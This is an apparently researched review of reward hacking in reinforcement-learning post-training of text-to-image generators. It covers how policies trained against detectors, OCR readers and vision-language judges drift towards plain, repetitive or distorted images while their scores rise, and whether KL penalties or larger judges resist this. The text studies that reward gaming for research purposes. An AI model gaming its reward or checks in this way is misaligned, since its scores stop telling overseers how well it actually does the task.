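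The FLUX.2-dev run more directly challenges the idea that binary verdicts protect image quality. Ban and colleagues used yes/no answers, and their method also limits illusory advantages. It divides by the spread of scores across a batch of 1,152 images instead of the 24 made for one prompt, so a group with tiny differences has little influence. The policy still lost detail when they trained it on the checklist alone.

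Training continues on other prompts even when every image for one prompt passes. Those updates change the same network, so they can also alter its images for prompts that already pass. A yes-or-no verdict will not detect any loss of detail that the question does not cover.

*AR-GRPO* (2025) rounded CLIP and HPSv2 scores to three levels to reduce reward hacking, but it also kept the unrounded scores in training, so the effect of rounding is unclear. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would train two copies of one generator with the same judge and questions, rewarding one with the probability of "yes" and the other with the yes/no verdict.

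## Why does image quality fall while the check is satisfied?

Image quality can fall during training even if the check judges every image correctly. One reason is that the check may give a good picture and a poor one the same score, so training doesn't favour the good one. The other is that plain pictures tend to pass more often than detailed ones because they contain less that can go wrong, so a reward for passing makes plain pictures more common.

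### What the best possible policy looks like

Both effects follow from the usual KL-penalised objective. For a single prompt, let π(x) be the probability that the policy gives to image x. The best policy maximises

Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) log( π(x) / π_ref(x) )

with the probabilities adding up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this in a few lines. Adding a multiplier λ for the constraint and setting the derivative for each image to zero gives

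r(x) − β( log( π(x) / π_ref(x) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0

Since β and λ are the same for every image, this rearranges to

π*(x) = π_ref(x) · exp( r(x) / β ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each image and multiplies it by a factor that depends only on the reward. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, start from the same formula for image generators.

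If two images have the same reward, training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. Suppose the reference model draws a well-formed handbag three times as often as a warped one, and both pass the check equally often. After training, the ratio is still three to one. So a reward that is insensitive to quality doesn't by itself make images worse at this optimum, but it doesn't prevent a decline that has another cause.

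### How selection favours plain pictures

Suppose that 30% of the reference model's images for a prompt are plain scenes, which pass 90% of the time, and 70% are detailed scenes, which pass 50% of the time. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and β is 0.5. The formula multiplies the probability of each passing image by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.39, and that of each failing image by 1. Dividing by the total gives the new shares:

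| Kind of image | Reference model | Best policy at β = 0.5 | Passing images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, passes | 27% | 40.2% | 43.5% |
| Plain, fails | 3% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Detailed, passes | 35% | 52.1% | 56.5% |
| Detailed, fails | 35% | 7.1% | 0% |

The pass rate rises from 62% to 92%, and the share of plain scenes rises from 30% to 40.8%. As β approaches zero, the pass rate approaches 100% and the share of plain scenes approaches 43.5%. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that of all the distributions that always pass, this limit is the closest to the reference model in KL divergence.

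Every verdict in this example is correct. Plain scenes gain share because fewer of them failed in the first place. Among the scenes that pass, detailed ones do not become rarer relative to plain ones.

The effect is larger on difficult prompts. If 30% of the images were plain scenes that passed 60% of the time, and the rest were detailed scenes that passed only 10% of the time, the overall pass rate would be 25%. This is close to the 24% pass rate of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval's position prompts before training. Keeping only the images that passed would raise the share of plain scenes to 72%.

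### What happens without the KL penalty?

When β is zero, the objective is the average reward, so any policy that generates only passing images gets the maximum score of 1. A policy that generates the same plain passing picture every time scores as well as one that keeps all the reference model's passing scenes. The objective therefore doesn't determine image quality, which depends on how training reaches a high score.

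That result need not be bad. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that, under idealised conditions, this kind of training ends at the passing distribution closest to where it started, even without a penalty. Each update reweights outputs the policy already produces, which keeps the policy near its starting point. In the example, training would stop at 43.5% plain scenes.

Their experiments used language models and a simulated robot, and the theorem assumes that the set of possible policies is convex. The result does not seem to hold for image generators, since Liu and colleagues' GenEval policy lost far more image quality without the penalty than with it.

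### What the example leaves out

The formula also limits how much selection can raise an image's share. In the example, keeping only passing images makes each of them about 1.6 times (1/0.62) as likely as before. In *GDRO*, FLUX.1-dev also started at about 0.62 on GenEval. If 1% of its images for a prompt with that pass rate had been flat drawings, selection could have raised their share to 1.6% at most. Yet by the end of training, many of its sample images were close to flat drawings. Selection among images the generator already made therefore can't explain the whole change.

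The example ignores the difficulty of learning. The ideal policy keeps exactly those detailed scenes that pass, so the network must learn what makes a detailed scene correct. Drawing plainer scenes may be easier to learn. Suppose the policy can change only the share of plain scenes and can't improve the pass rate of either kind. The best plain share is then 49% at β = 0.5. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.1, it rises to 96%, far above the 43.5% limit for the ideal policy.

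Dymetman demonstrates the same mechanism with a very small text model. The model writes three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and passes if the first and last match. Each choice depends only on the previous symbol, so the model can't compare the last symbol with the first. The easiest way to pass is to repeat one symbol. At β = 0.2, the three sequences that repeat one symbol throughout made up 97% of the output, and at β = 0.1, the single sequence 000 made up 97%. About half of the ideal policy's output would have been the other six passing sequences. Real image generators are far more capable, so this example shows how a collapse can happen but not how often it does.

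The example also assumes a fixed reference model. Some faster algorithms measure changes against a copy of the policy that they update during training, so the formula applies repeatedly. Repetition cannot take the ideal policy past the 43.5% limit with a pass/fail reward, but small differences in a graded reward accumulate. If large lettering scores 1.0 on an OCR reward and small lettering scores 0.9, one round at β = 0.5 multiplies the odds of large lettering by 1.22, and twenty rounds multiply them by about 55.

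Zhu, Wang and colleagues observed this kind of drift on text-rendering prompts. When the moving copy followed the policy closely, training was faster, but the divergence from the original generator became large and unstable. The pictures collapsed to plain text on flat backgrounds, which still satisfied the OCR reward.

The β of 0.5 in the example is not comparable with the 0.04 that Liu and colleagues used, because the example leaves out two features of Flow-GRPO. Flow-GRPO divides rewards by their spread within a group, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) shows that the best policy then also depends on the pass rate of the previous version of the policy.

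Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* that the penalty used in practice applies to the denoising steps, so it can also penalize a policy for producing the same images through different steps.

Every verdict in the example is correct. If the detector misses objects in busy scenes, or the text reader gets small words wrong, detailed pictures fail the check even more often and selection against them gets stronger.

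### How often do checks overlook distortion?

Hong and colleagues tested insensitivity directly with their 202 pairs of clean and distorted images, which people had labelled. The researchers counted how often each scorer gave the clean image the higher score:

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Distorted image higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
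| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 |

Grounding DINO gave the clean and distorted images the same score in 71% of pairs, and ORM did so in 74%. When the scores differed, the clean image scored higher about three times out of four, so neither model systematically rewarded distortion.

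The scores meant to measure appearance did no better. DeQA was barely above chance. The aesthetic score and MANIQA, another quality rater, gave the distorted image the higher score more often than not. These scorers may respond to sharpness, colour or lighting, which can all be good even when a hand has the wrong number of fingers.

This result weakens some of the evidence that image quality held up in other experiments. DeQA scores barely fell when Liu and colleagues trained on GenEval with a KL penalty. That is good evidence that the images did not become blurred or noisy, but little evidence that limbs and objects kept their shape. ImageReward did best among the existing scorers, and it still gave the distorted image a higher score in 62 pairs.

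Two trained generators can also get nearly the same reward and differ greatly in quality. Zhu, Wang and colleagues compared two versions of the AWM algorithm, with and without classifier-free guidance. The version without guidance got a slightly higher OCR reward, 0.97 compared with 0.96. But its ImageReward score on DrawBench was −0.64, while the version with guidance scored 0.96 and the original generator scored 0.87.

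### Janus-Pro under four rewards

Hong and colleagues also trained Janus-Pro-1B, which builds an image piece by piece instead of removing noise, separately on four rewards: the preference predictor HPS, Grounding DINO, ORM, and a combination of HPS and Grounding DINO. Each run lasted about 3,000 steps, but they plotted only the first 1,200 steps of the HPS run because its metrics collapsed soon afterwards.

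| Training reward | What rose | What fell | How the images changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS and aesthetic scores | Grounding DINO and ORM scores | Vivid, oversaturated colours and less accurate objects |
| Grounding DINO | Its own score | HPS, aesthetic and DeQA scores | Simpler scenes centred on the objects |
| ORM | Its own score | HPS, aesthetic and DeQA scores | Simpler scenes centred on the objects |
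| HPS and Grounding DINO | Moderate, steadier gains | No single clear loss reported | Still oversaturated and unrealistic |

PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently in any run. Both faithfulness rewards produced plain images, as selection predicts, even though one uses a detector and the other a vision-language model. HPS, which rewards general appeal, led to busier, more colourful backgrounds. Plainness therefore depends on what is rewarded and is not a general result of reinforcement learning on this generator.

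Combining the rewards helped only partly, because gains on HPS still dominated. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes a similar imbalance with vision-language rewards. In one set-up, the most easily quantified aim tended to dominate the assessment, and training largely neglected the vaguer ones.

All four Janus-Pro policies produced structural artifacts, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, overlapping outlines and a human body with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues say that current rewards universally miss such artifacts. Scores from ArtifactReward, a separate distortion detector they built, did not improve meaningfully during any run. The larger Janus-Pro-7B behaved similarly.

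A failure to remove artifacts is not the same as an increase in them, however. On two benchmarks that use models as judges, many of the trained policies matched or beat the original generator. WISE has GPT-4o rate realism, and EvalAlign's faithfulness score measures how plausible the contents of an image are:

| Training reward | WISE realism, 1B | WISE realism, 7B | EvalAlign, 1B | EvalAlign, 7B |
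|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

Hong and colleagues found that realism rose under every reward for the 1B generator. For the 7B generator, it fell under HPS and Grounding DINO but rose under the other two rewards. EvalAlign scores barely changed in most cases. The smaller generator started from a much lower level, so training may have fixed obvious flaws that the larger one seldom produced.

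Neither generator learned from the rewards to draw well-formed objects, and the preference and quality scores tracked during training often fell. These results do not establish that the failure is universal, and the benchmarks do not show that distortions became more common. A human count of artifacts before and after training would be better evidence, but none is reported.

### How much of the loss comes from selection?

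Zhang and Liu found that 13% of the original generator's GenEval images failed only because of extra copies, which supports the basic premise of selection. A busy scene has more chances to include an extra copy, so an exact-count rule rejects busy scenes more often, even when the detector counts correctly.

The policy trained on stored images in *GDRO* helps separate the effects of selection and drift. When it scored about 0.85 on GenEval, its coherence rating had fallen by 0.04 and its style rating by 0.07. At the same score, Flow-GRPO's ratings had fallen by 0.09 and 0.12, respectively. About half the loss therefore occurred without repeated scoring of new images. Some of that half may come from the training method itself, so it only roughly indicates the effect of selection.

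A cleaner way to estimate the effect of selection is to keep only the original generator's images that pass the check, which requires no training. These images follow exactly the distribution in the last column of the worked example. If they were nearly as plain as the trained policy's images, selection would explain most of the change. If they were much richer, the cause would be how the policy learned.

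The loss of image quality also seems to grow late in training. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained a generator to raise its CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches the prompt, and tracked two scores that predict human preference. After 200 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 3.4% and both preference scores had fallen by less than 0.1%. After 400 steps, the CLIP score was up 7.3%, while the preference scores were down 2.8% and 4.4%. Most of the 4.4% fall came in the final 100 steps, when CLIP gained less than one percentage point. A likely reason is that the generator first fixes mistakes that also bother people and later has mainly superficial gains left to make.

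### Why single-image scores miss repetition

A policy can also lose variety without making any individual picture worse. Passaro and colleagues measured the average perceptual distance between 64 images for the same prompt. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the distance was 0.302 before training and 0.155 after Flow-GRPO had raised its GenEval score to 0.95. Two faster algorithms, DiffusionNFT and AWM, reduced it to about 0.1.

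ImageReward and PickScore cannot register this loss because, like the GenEval reward, they judge one image at a time.

A stronger KL penalty recovers some variety. With the RAM algorithm, Passaro and colleagues raised distance from 0.163 to 0.184 by increasing the penalty's weight, β, from 1 to 3, but at β = 4, RAM no longer reached 0.95 on GenEval.

*APT* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning also greatly reduced the diversity of two newer generators, Lens and Mage-Flow. On the OneIG benchmark, which includes diversity in its average, this loss sometimes outweighed the gains, so the trained generator scored lower overall than the original.

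## How much of the gain in score is a real gain in following prompts?

Most of the gain on short object prompts is probably real, at least for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained with a KL penalty. The model also improved on objects, counts and kinds of prompt that it had not seen in training. But nearly all the evidence comes from automatic checks, and many of the tests use the same detector that was used to compute the reward.

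### Do the skills carry over to new prompts?

Liu and colleagues tested this in three ways. They trained a policy on 60 of GenEval's 80 object types and tested it on the other 20. For counting, they trained on prompts for two to four objects and tested on prompts for five or six. They also ran their main GenEval policy on T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with quite different objects and relationships.

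| Test | Original generator | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval tasks, 20 unseen object types | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Position prompts only, unseen object types | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| Five or six objects | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| T2I-CompBench++: colour | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| T2I-CompBench++: shape | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| T2I-CompBench++: texture | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| T2I-CompBench++: 2D position | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| T2I-CompBench++: 3D position | 0.37 | 0.45 |
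| T2I-CompBench++: counting | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| T2I-CompBench++: other relationships | 0.31 | 0.32 |

The first test shows that the policy learned more than how to draw particular objects in particular arrangements. Counting carried over less well, and the policy still failed more than half the prompts for five or six objects.

The first two tests use GenEval's detector and rules, so they could share the errors of the training reward. If the detector finds well-separated objects more easily, it will do so for the 20 new types too. T2I-CompBench++ is more independent, but Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, note that the original T2I-CompBench also relies on object detectors and image-text matching models. The biggest gain on T2I-CompBench++ was in 2D position, where keeping objects apart is likely to raise the score with any detector.

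Zhang and Liu found that prompts with new objects improve more slowly. They trained a policy only on position prompts, again leaving out 20 object types, and looked at its results on prompts the original generator had failed in all 32 attempts. After 95,000 training images, the policy passed 41% of the time if both objects had appeared in training and 13% if neither had. So the policy seems to learn "left of" partly object by object. Liu and colleagues trained for much longer and reached 84% on position prompts with unseen objects, which suggests that most of this gap eventually closes.

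### What could the original generator already do?

Training can raise a generator's score by teaching it something new or by making it succeed more often at what it could already do. To distinguish the two, Zhang and Liu measured how many images the original generator needed to match the trained generator's pass rate with a single image, counting the original as successful if at least one of its images passed.

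For five of GenEval's six tasks, the original generator needed between 4 and 10 images to match the trained one. Having the detector pick the best of eight images from the original generator recovered 90% of the gain on those tasks without any training. Training mostly made the generator succeed more often on prompts it could already follow. This is a real gain for someone who wants the first image to be right, but it adds little new ability.

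On position prompts, by contrast, the original generator got at least one of 128 images right for only 89% of prompts, while a single image from the trained policy passed 94% of the time. Picking the best of eight images recovered only 41% of the gain.

The strongest evidence of learning comes from the 31 position prompts that the original generator failed in all 32 attempts. Zhang and Liu drew 128 images for each prompt. Among the images in which the detector found both objects, the original generator had arranged them correctly in 5%, compared with 98% for the trained policy. This difference can't be explained by objects becoming easier to detect, because the comparison excludes images in which the detector missed either one.

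But the position rule may explain part of it. GenEval can fail a correct picture of a suitcase under a table because their bounding boxes overlap too much. The original generator often drew overlapping objects, so a person would probably have passed more of its images than the detector did.

Zhang and Liu also examined the policy that Liu and colleagues had trained on text. On 200 prompts, the average OCR reward rose from 0.54 to 0.92, and the share of images with exactly the right text rose from 19% to 64%. This large improvement fits the user study in which people saw better spelling after training. But the text reader still detected a mistake in more than a third of the images, even though an average reward of 0.92 sounds close to perfect.

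Some of the gain in writing text was new ability. The original generator never wrote 42 of the phrases correctly in 32 attempts, and the trained policy wrote 37 of those correctly at least once. Phrases of 17 or more characters remained hard, though accuracy on them rose from 10% to 51%.

### How far has GenEval drifted from human judgement?

GenEval agreed well with human judgments in 2023, but Kamath and colleagues found that it now marks many correct images as wrong. They used eight generators to make one image each for GenEval's 553 prompts, and six of the generators to make a second set from longer, rewritten prompts. Three people judged each image, for a total of 23,226 judgments.

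| Generator | GenEval score | Share of images people passed |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8% | 75.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

On the original prompts, the gap was about 3 points or less for the two oldest generators and 17.7 points for Gemini. People passed more images from Gemini than from any other generator, but it scored lower on GenEval than both Qwen-Image and Bagel. With rewritten prompts, people passed about 95% or more of the images from each of the four newest generators, so the benchmark has little room left to measure progress.

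Kamath and colleagues attribute the detector's errors to its training data. In COCO, dining tables usually appear from above with chairs or people around them. When Bagel drew a dining table differently, the detector labelled it a bench. It also labelled a toothbrush, correctly placed above a bus, as a bird, probably because COCO's toothbrushes are in bathrooms and its birds are in the sky. Newer generators draw many things in ways that COCO's photographs do not cover.

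During training, a policy can raise its score by redrawing an already correct table so that the detector recognises it. Such a change may do no harm, but it is not a gain in following prompts.

The human study gives a rough estimate of how large this effect could be. It did not include Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the model Liu and colleagues trained, but GenEval's scores were 5 points too low for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and 7 points too low for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. If the error was similar for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, people would have passed 68% to 70% of its images before training, compared with GenEval's 63%. If people also passed at least 95% of the images made after training, the real gain would be at least 25 of the reported 32 points.

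In *GDRO*, FLUX.1-dev rose from 0.62 to 0.89, and the same calculation suggests that at least 17 of the 28 points are a real gain. Both estimates assume that the detector passes no more of the trained policy's images than people would. Exploitation would make that assumption false, and only people judging the trained policy's images could confirm it.

### How does GenEval 2 score prompts instead?

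GenEval 2 replaces the detector with a vision-language model and makes the prompts harder. Its 800 prompts draw on 40 objects, 18 attributes such as colours and materials, nine relationships and the numbers two to seven. Each prompt has between three and ten requirements, with 100 prompts for each number of requirements.

Soft-TIFA, which averages a judge's probabilities, takes its questions from the same templates as the prompts, so the questions cover every requirement. The prompt "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven questions, which cover the presence of each object, the two counts, the colour, the material and the spatial relationship.

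FLUX.1-dev got both counts wrong on this prompt. The judge gave almost zero probability to each correct count and 0.99 to each of the other five answers. These seven probabilities have an arithmetic mean of 0.71, which reflects how many requirements the image met, and a geometric mean of 0.01, which reflects that the image as a whole is wrong.

Kamath and colleagues compared the methods by how often a correct image scored higher than an incorrect one. With Qwen3-VL as the judge, this happened 94.5% of the time for the geometric version of Soft-TIFA, 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. With older judges, VQAScore became less accurate on generators released after the judge, while Soft-TIFA stayed more accurate. They suggest that answers to small questions are less affected by changes in how images look, but they expect that Soft-TIFA could also drift.

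Gemini's geometric mean on Soft-TIFA was 44.6 out of 100, but people found only 31% of its images fully correct, so the score shouldn't be read as a pass rate. The judge also scored recent generators much lower than people did on verbs such as "chasing", with an average of 31 out of 100 compared with 65.

Half of the objects in GenEval 2 are not in COCO, so it would be a useful test for a policy trained on the GenEval reward. If the policy has mainly learned to draw what the COCO detector recognises, it should improve less on flamingos and trumpets than on bicycles and cows.

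Other kinds of training have also raised GenEval 2 scores. *DeFlowCritic* (2026) trained generators with a critic that learned from 5,000 reference images. This raised the GenEval 2 score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large from 19.1 to 25.8 and that of FLUX.1-dev from 21.4 to 28.5. Both models' HPSv3 preference scores rose too.

*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language critic to identify the mistake in each image and trained the generator towards the correction. The generators were trained on half of GenEval 2's prompts and tested on the rest. The geometric mean rose by 11.1 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 11.4 for Qwen-Image-2512, but by 1.9 for FLUX.2-klein. The critic and Soft-TIFA's judge are both Qwen models and might share errors, so Li, Chen and colleagues also scored the images with InternVL3.5, which is from another model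 family, and with GenEval's detector.

These gains show that post-training can improve results on harder prompts. Neither method used the GenEval reward, so we can't tell from these gains whether that reward would do the same.

### Where does the corrected score peak?

Drift concerns whether images match their prompts. The corrected score in *GDRO* multiplies the task reward by a term based on UnifiedReward's ratings, so it also reflects picture quality. For text, those ratings include alignment with the prompt, coherence and style.

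When *GDRO* trained FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO on the GenEval reward, the corrected score peaked after about 100 GPU-hours, but the raw score was still climbing when the run ended at 340. The stage that scored 0.85 came at 250 GPU-hours, well after the peak. By this measure, a developer who waited for the raw score to level off would have trained far too long.

On text rendering, the corrected score rose from 0.449 for the original generator to 0.548 when the OCR reward reached 0.87, then fell to 0.481 when the reward reached 0.95. The policy trained with GDRO scored higher, at 0.570 for a reward of 0.87.

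The corrected score can fall when images get worse, even if the raw score rises. In one run with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse images, the raw GenEval score rose from 0.62 to 0.65 while some images began to degrade. The corrected score fell from 0.465 to 0.416.

Its main weakness is that the quality rating comes from another learned judge. *GDRO* acknowledges that UnifiedReward can't measure the degree of exploitation precisely. In the test by Hong and colleagues, UnifiedReward also often failed to rate clean images above distorted ones. A policy could therefore produce malformed objects without lowering its corrected score much.

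In the text results, the corrected score is slightly higher for the policy at 0.95 than for the original generator (0.481 against 0.449). People in the user study, however, preferred the original for both quality and match to the prompt. They preferred the trained policies' spelling, but the comparison suggests that the corrected score gives too little weight to the losses in quality and prompt match.

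The late decline on GenEval also depends on the formula subtracting 3 from the quality rating. If it subtracted 2.5, the score would have risen from 0.77 at the start to 0.90 after 680 steps and 0.91 after 920. The peak is therefore better evidence that quality was falling than that training should have stopped there.

### Why do two studies disagree about reward hacking?

Liu and colleagues report that "very little reward hacking occurred" with Flow-GRPO, meaning that the rewards did not rise at a noticeable cost in image quality or diversity. *GDRO* describes severe reward hacking with the same algorithm. The two studies used similar training settings in some respects, including groups of 24 images and a resolution of 512 by 512 pixels, but they differed in several others:

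| | Liu and colleagues | *GDRO* |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FLUX.1-dev |
| KL penalty in Flow-GRPO | β = 0.04 | Not reported |
| Highest GenEval score | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Prompts used to judge quality | DrawBench | GenEval-style test prompts |
| Evidence about quality | Five automatic scores | UnifiedReward and sample images |

FLUX.1-dev's pictures had already lost most of their detail at a GenEval score of 0.85, while Stable Diffusion reached 0.95 with almost no loss of quality on DrawBench. So a later stopping point can't explain the disagreement on its own.

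The KL penalty is a more likely cause. Liu and colleagues tuned its strength to keep the policy close to the original generator throughout training, and they too saw serious damage when they removed it. If *GDRO* ran Flow-GRPO with a weak penalty or none, its result would agree with theirs. The right strength may also differ between generators and tasks. In *GDRO*'s experiments with its own method, a weaker constraint worked better on GenEval but made the pictures collapse on the text task.

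The KL penalty doesn't fully explain why image quality holds up, either. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) used the GenEval reward with no KL penalty on FUDOKI, a generator that builds images from discrete units. Five of the six quality and preference scores on DrawBench rose, and the aesthetic score fell slightly. This run used a different algorithm and a different generator, so it is unclear which of them preserved image quality.

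The choice of test prompts could also make the two studies look more opposed than they are. Zhang and Liu saw plain backgrounds in images that Liu and colleagues' own penalised policy generated from GenEval's position prompts, but DrawBench's varied prompts don't reveal this problem.

Zhang and Liu's results also count against the claim about diversity. Even among correct images, the average distance between this policy's images for the same prompt fell from 0.34 to 0.24, so a drop in mistakes doesn't explain all of the lost variety.

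"Very little reward hacking" fairly describes the penalised policy's picture quality on DrawBench, as far as automatic scores can measure it, but is too generous for the policy's variety and its pictures on GenEval prompts. *GDRO*'s finding of severe exploitation is well supported for text, where people judged the images, but less so for GenEval, which had no human judgments. Training FLUX.1-dev with several known penalty strengths and having people judge the images on both sets of prompts would show how much of the disagreement comes from the penalty.

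## Do stronger judges resist exploitation better?

Image generators usually follow prompts better when trained with larger judges, at least up to judges of about 30 billion parameters. But there is no good evidence yet that larger judges are harder to exploit, and training FLUX.2-dev with a 27-billion-parameter judge went wrong in two ways. GenEval's detector dates from before 2023 and misjudges many modern images, so a stronger judge is an obvious remedy.

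### What "stronger" can mean

People call a judge stronger when it agrees with human raters more often on ordinary images, or when it is a larger model. Neither guarantees robustness to exploitation, which is how well the judge's scores still match human opinion on images from a policy trained against it.

A judge can be very accurate and still be easy to exploit. Suppose that 60% of a generator's images are correct and score 0.9, while 39% are wrong and score 0. The last 1% are also wrong, but a quirk raises their score to 1.0. The judge is right about 99% of the images. If training repeatedly reweights the policy's own images with β = 0.5, each round multiplies the ratio of quirky to correct images by 1.22. The quirky images make up about 48% of the output after 20 rounds and 98% after 40.

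A second judge might wrongly fail one correct image in ten at random and never pass a wrong one. It is less accurate than the first, but a policy trained on it would end up drawing correct images. Training leads to exploitation when some kind of wrong image reliably outscores the right ones, and a test on ordinary images may contain few or none of that kind.

### The case for larger judges

The main evidence for larger judges comes from *RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues at ByteDance, 2025), which trained judges with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 26 billion parameters. Each judge sees the prompt, a new image and a reference image, with instructions to compare objects, text, style and surroundings. The reward is the probability the judge gives to "yes" when asked whether the new image is better, so it is a preference judge with a strong focus on prompt faithfulness. The judge chooses the reference images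 by comparing several candidates for each prompt, all made by the generator before reinforcement learning.

The team trained FLUX.1-dev and ByteDance's own Seedream 3.0 with ReFL, an algorithm that calculates how small changes to an image would raise the judge's score and adjusts the generator accordingly. People then checked whether images for 240 prompts showed the main things requested. The maximum score was 100.

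| Judge size | Accuracy on familiar pairs | Accuracy on unfamiliar pairs | FLUX.1-dev, rated by people | Seedream 3.0, rated by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | | | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion | 64.7% | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 69.4% | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4 billion | 65.4% | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 74.9% | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 78.4% | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

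Judge size made a large difference for Seedream, which gained 10.7 points with the largest judge and 0.8 with the smallest. FLUX.1-dev got more than half of its total gain from the smallest judge. Increasing the judge from 8 to 26 billion parameters added 0.6 points, which is probably too little to mean much with 240 prompts.

The researchers found a similar trend in video. People compared videos from the trained and original versions of Seedance, another ByteDance generator. The score was the share of the trained version's videos they found better minus the share they found worse. The score rose from 28% with the smallest judge to 49% with the largest for videos made from text, and from 29% to 47% for videos that started from an image.

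The accuracy columns show that a judge's accuracy on ordinary images is a poor guide to how well it works in training. The familiar pairs came from the same collection as the judges' training data, and the unfamiliar pairs came from other public datasets. The 4-billion-parameter judge was less accurate than the 2-billion-parameter one on familiar pairs, but Seedream scored 4.2 points higher after training with it. Wu, Gao and colleagues conclude that accuracy on unfamiliar pairs predicts training results better. It is still an imperfect predictor, because the 4- and 8-billion-parameter judges were equally accurate on unfamiliar pairs, but the Seedream models trained with them differed by 2.1 points.

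Much of the benefit of a larger judge may come from its ability to pick good images rather than from robustness. The team also used the judges to select the most promising partly finished images while Seedream was generating them, without training Seedream. Seedream's score rose from 74.1 to 75.1 with the smallest judge and to 80.5 with the largest. This better selection alone would make a larger judge more useful for training, even if it were no harder to exploit.

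How the judge produced its score also mattered. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, FLUX.1-dev scored 70.8 when an added output layer produced the reward from a single image, 71.6 when the reward was the probability of "yes" for a single image, and 73.0 when the judge also saw a reference image. The 2.2-point gain from the first method to the third is close to the 2.9 points that FLUX.1-dev gained from a judge 26 times as large.

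People in this study rated whether the images matched their prompts, not how good they looked. Flat backgrounds or lost detail would barely affect these scores, so the results do not show whether larger judges protect image quality.

### Does a varied score mean that a policy is not exploiting its judge?

Wu, Gao and colleagues base their claim about exploitation on how much the reward varied. With the 26-billion-parameter judge, the scores still varied widely late in training. With the 1- and 2-billion-parameter judges, the variation shrank early and almost disappeared. They interpret low variance as a sign that the policy has settled on uniform, high-scoring images, and high variance as a sign of resistance to exploitation.

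Their human ratings do not fit this interpretation well. People rated the policies trained on the smallest judges as matching prompts better than the original generators did, even though those policies' rewards had stopped varying. If the policies were exploiting their judges, they must have damaged something that people were not asked to rate.

Low variance in a judge's scores can also be a sign that the policy is succeeding. If the judge scores each image 1 or 0 and a share p of them pass, the variance is p(1 − p). Even with a perfect judge, the variance therefore falls from 0.25 to 0.0475 as the pass rate rises from 50% to 95%.

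A policy can also lose all its variety while the variance stays high. The total variance of the reward has two parts:

Var(r) = E[ Var(r | c) ] + Var( E[ r | c ] )

Here r is the reward and c is the prompt. The first part measures how much scores differ between images for the same prompt, and the second measures how much the average score differs between prompts. Suppose a policy always draws the same picture for a given prompt, and its pictures pass for half the prompts and fail for the rest. Then the first part is 0, but the total variance is 0.25, the highest possible for a pass/fail score. Wu, Gao and colleagues measured variance over windows of 1,000 training iterations, which presumably covered many prompts.

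Different judges may also use different parts of the scale. A small judge might score a set of images between 0.55 and 0.65, while a larger one ranks them in the same order but scores them between 0.1 and 0.9. If the relative spacing is also the same, the larger judge's scores have 64 times the variance.

In *UniWorld-V2*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in image editing when they trained Qwen-Image-Edit with judges of 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The variance collapsed early with the two smaller judges and stayed high with the largest. The policy trained with the 3-billion-parameter judge also made edits that strayed from the source image. Edits strayed less with the 7-billion-parameter judge.

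The straying edits are better evidence of exploitation than the variance, because anyone can see them. But the paper shows them as examples and includes no human comparison of the policies trained on different judges. On the automatic benchmark GEdit-Bench, the original editor scored 7.54, compared with 7.66 after training on the 7-billion-parameter judge and 7.74 after training on the 32-billion one. Training on the smaller judge produced most of that gain, even though the researchers say that judge was still being exploited.

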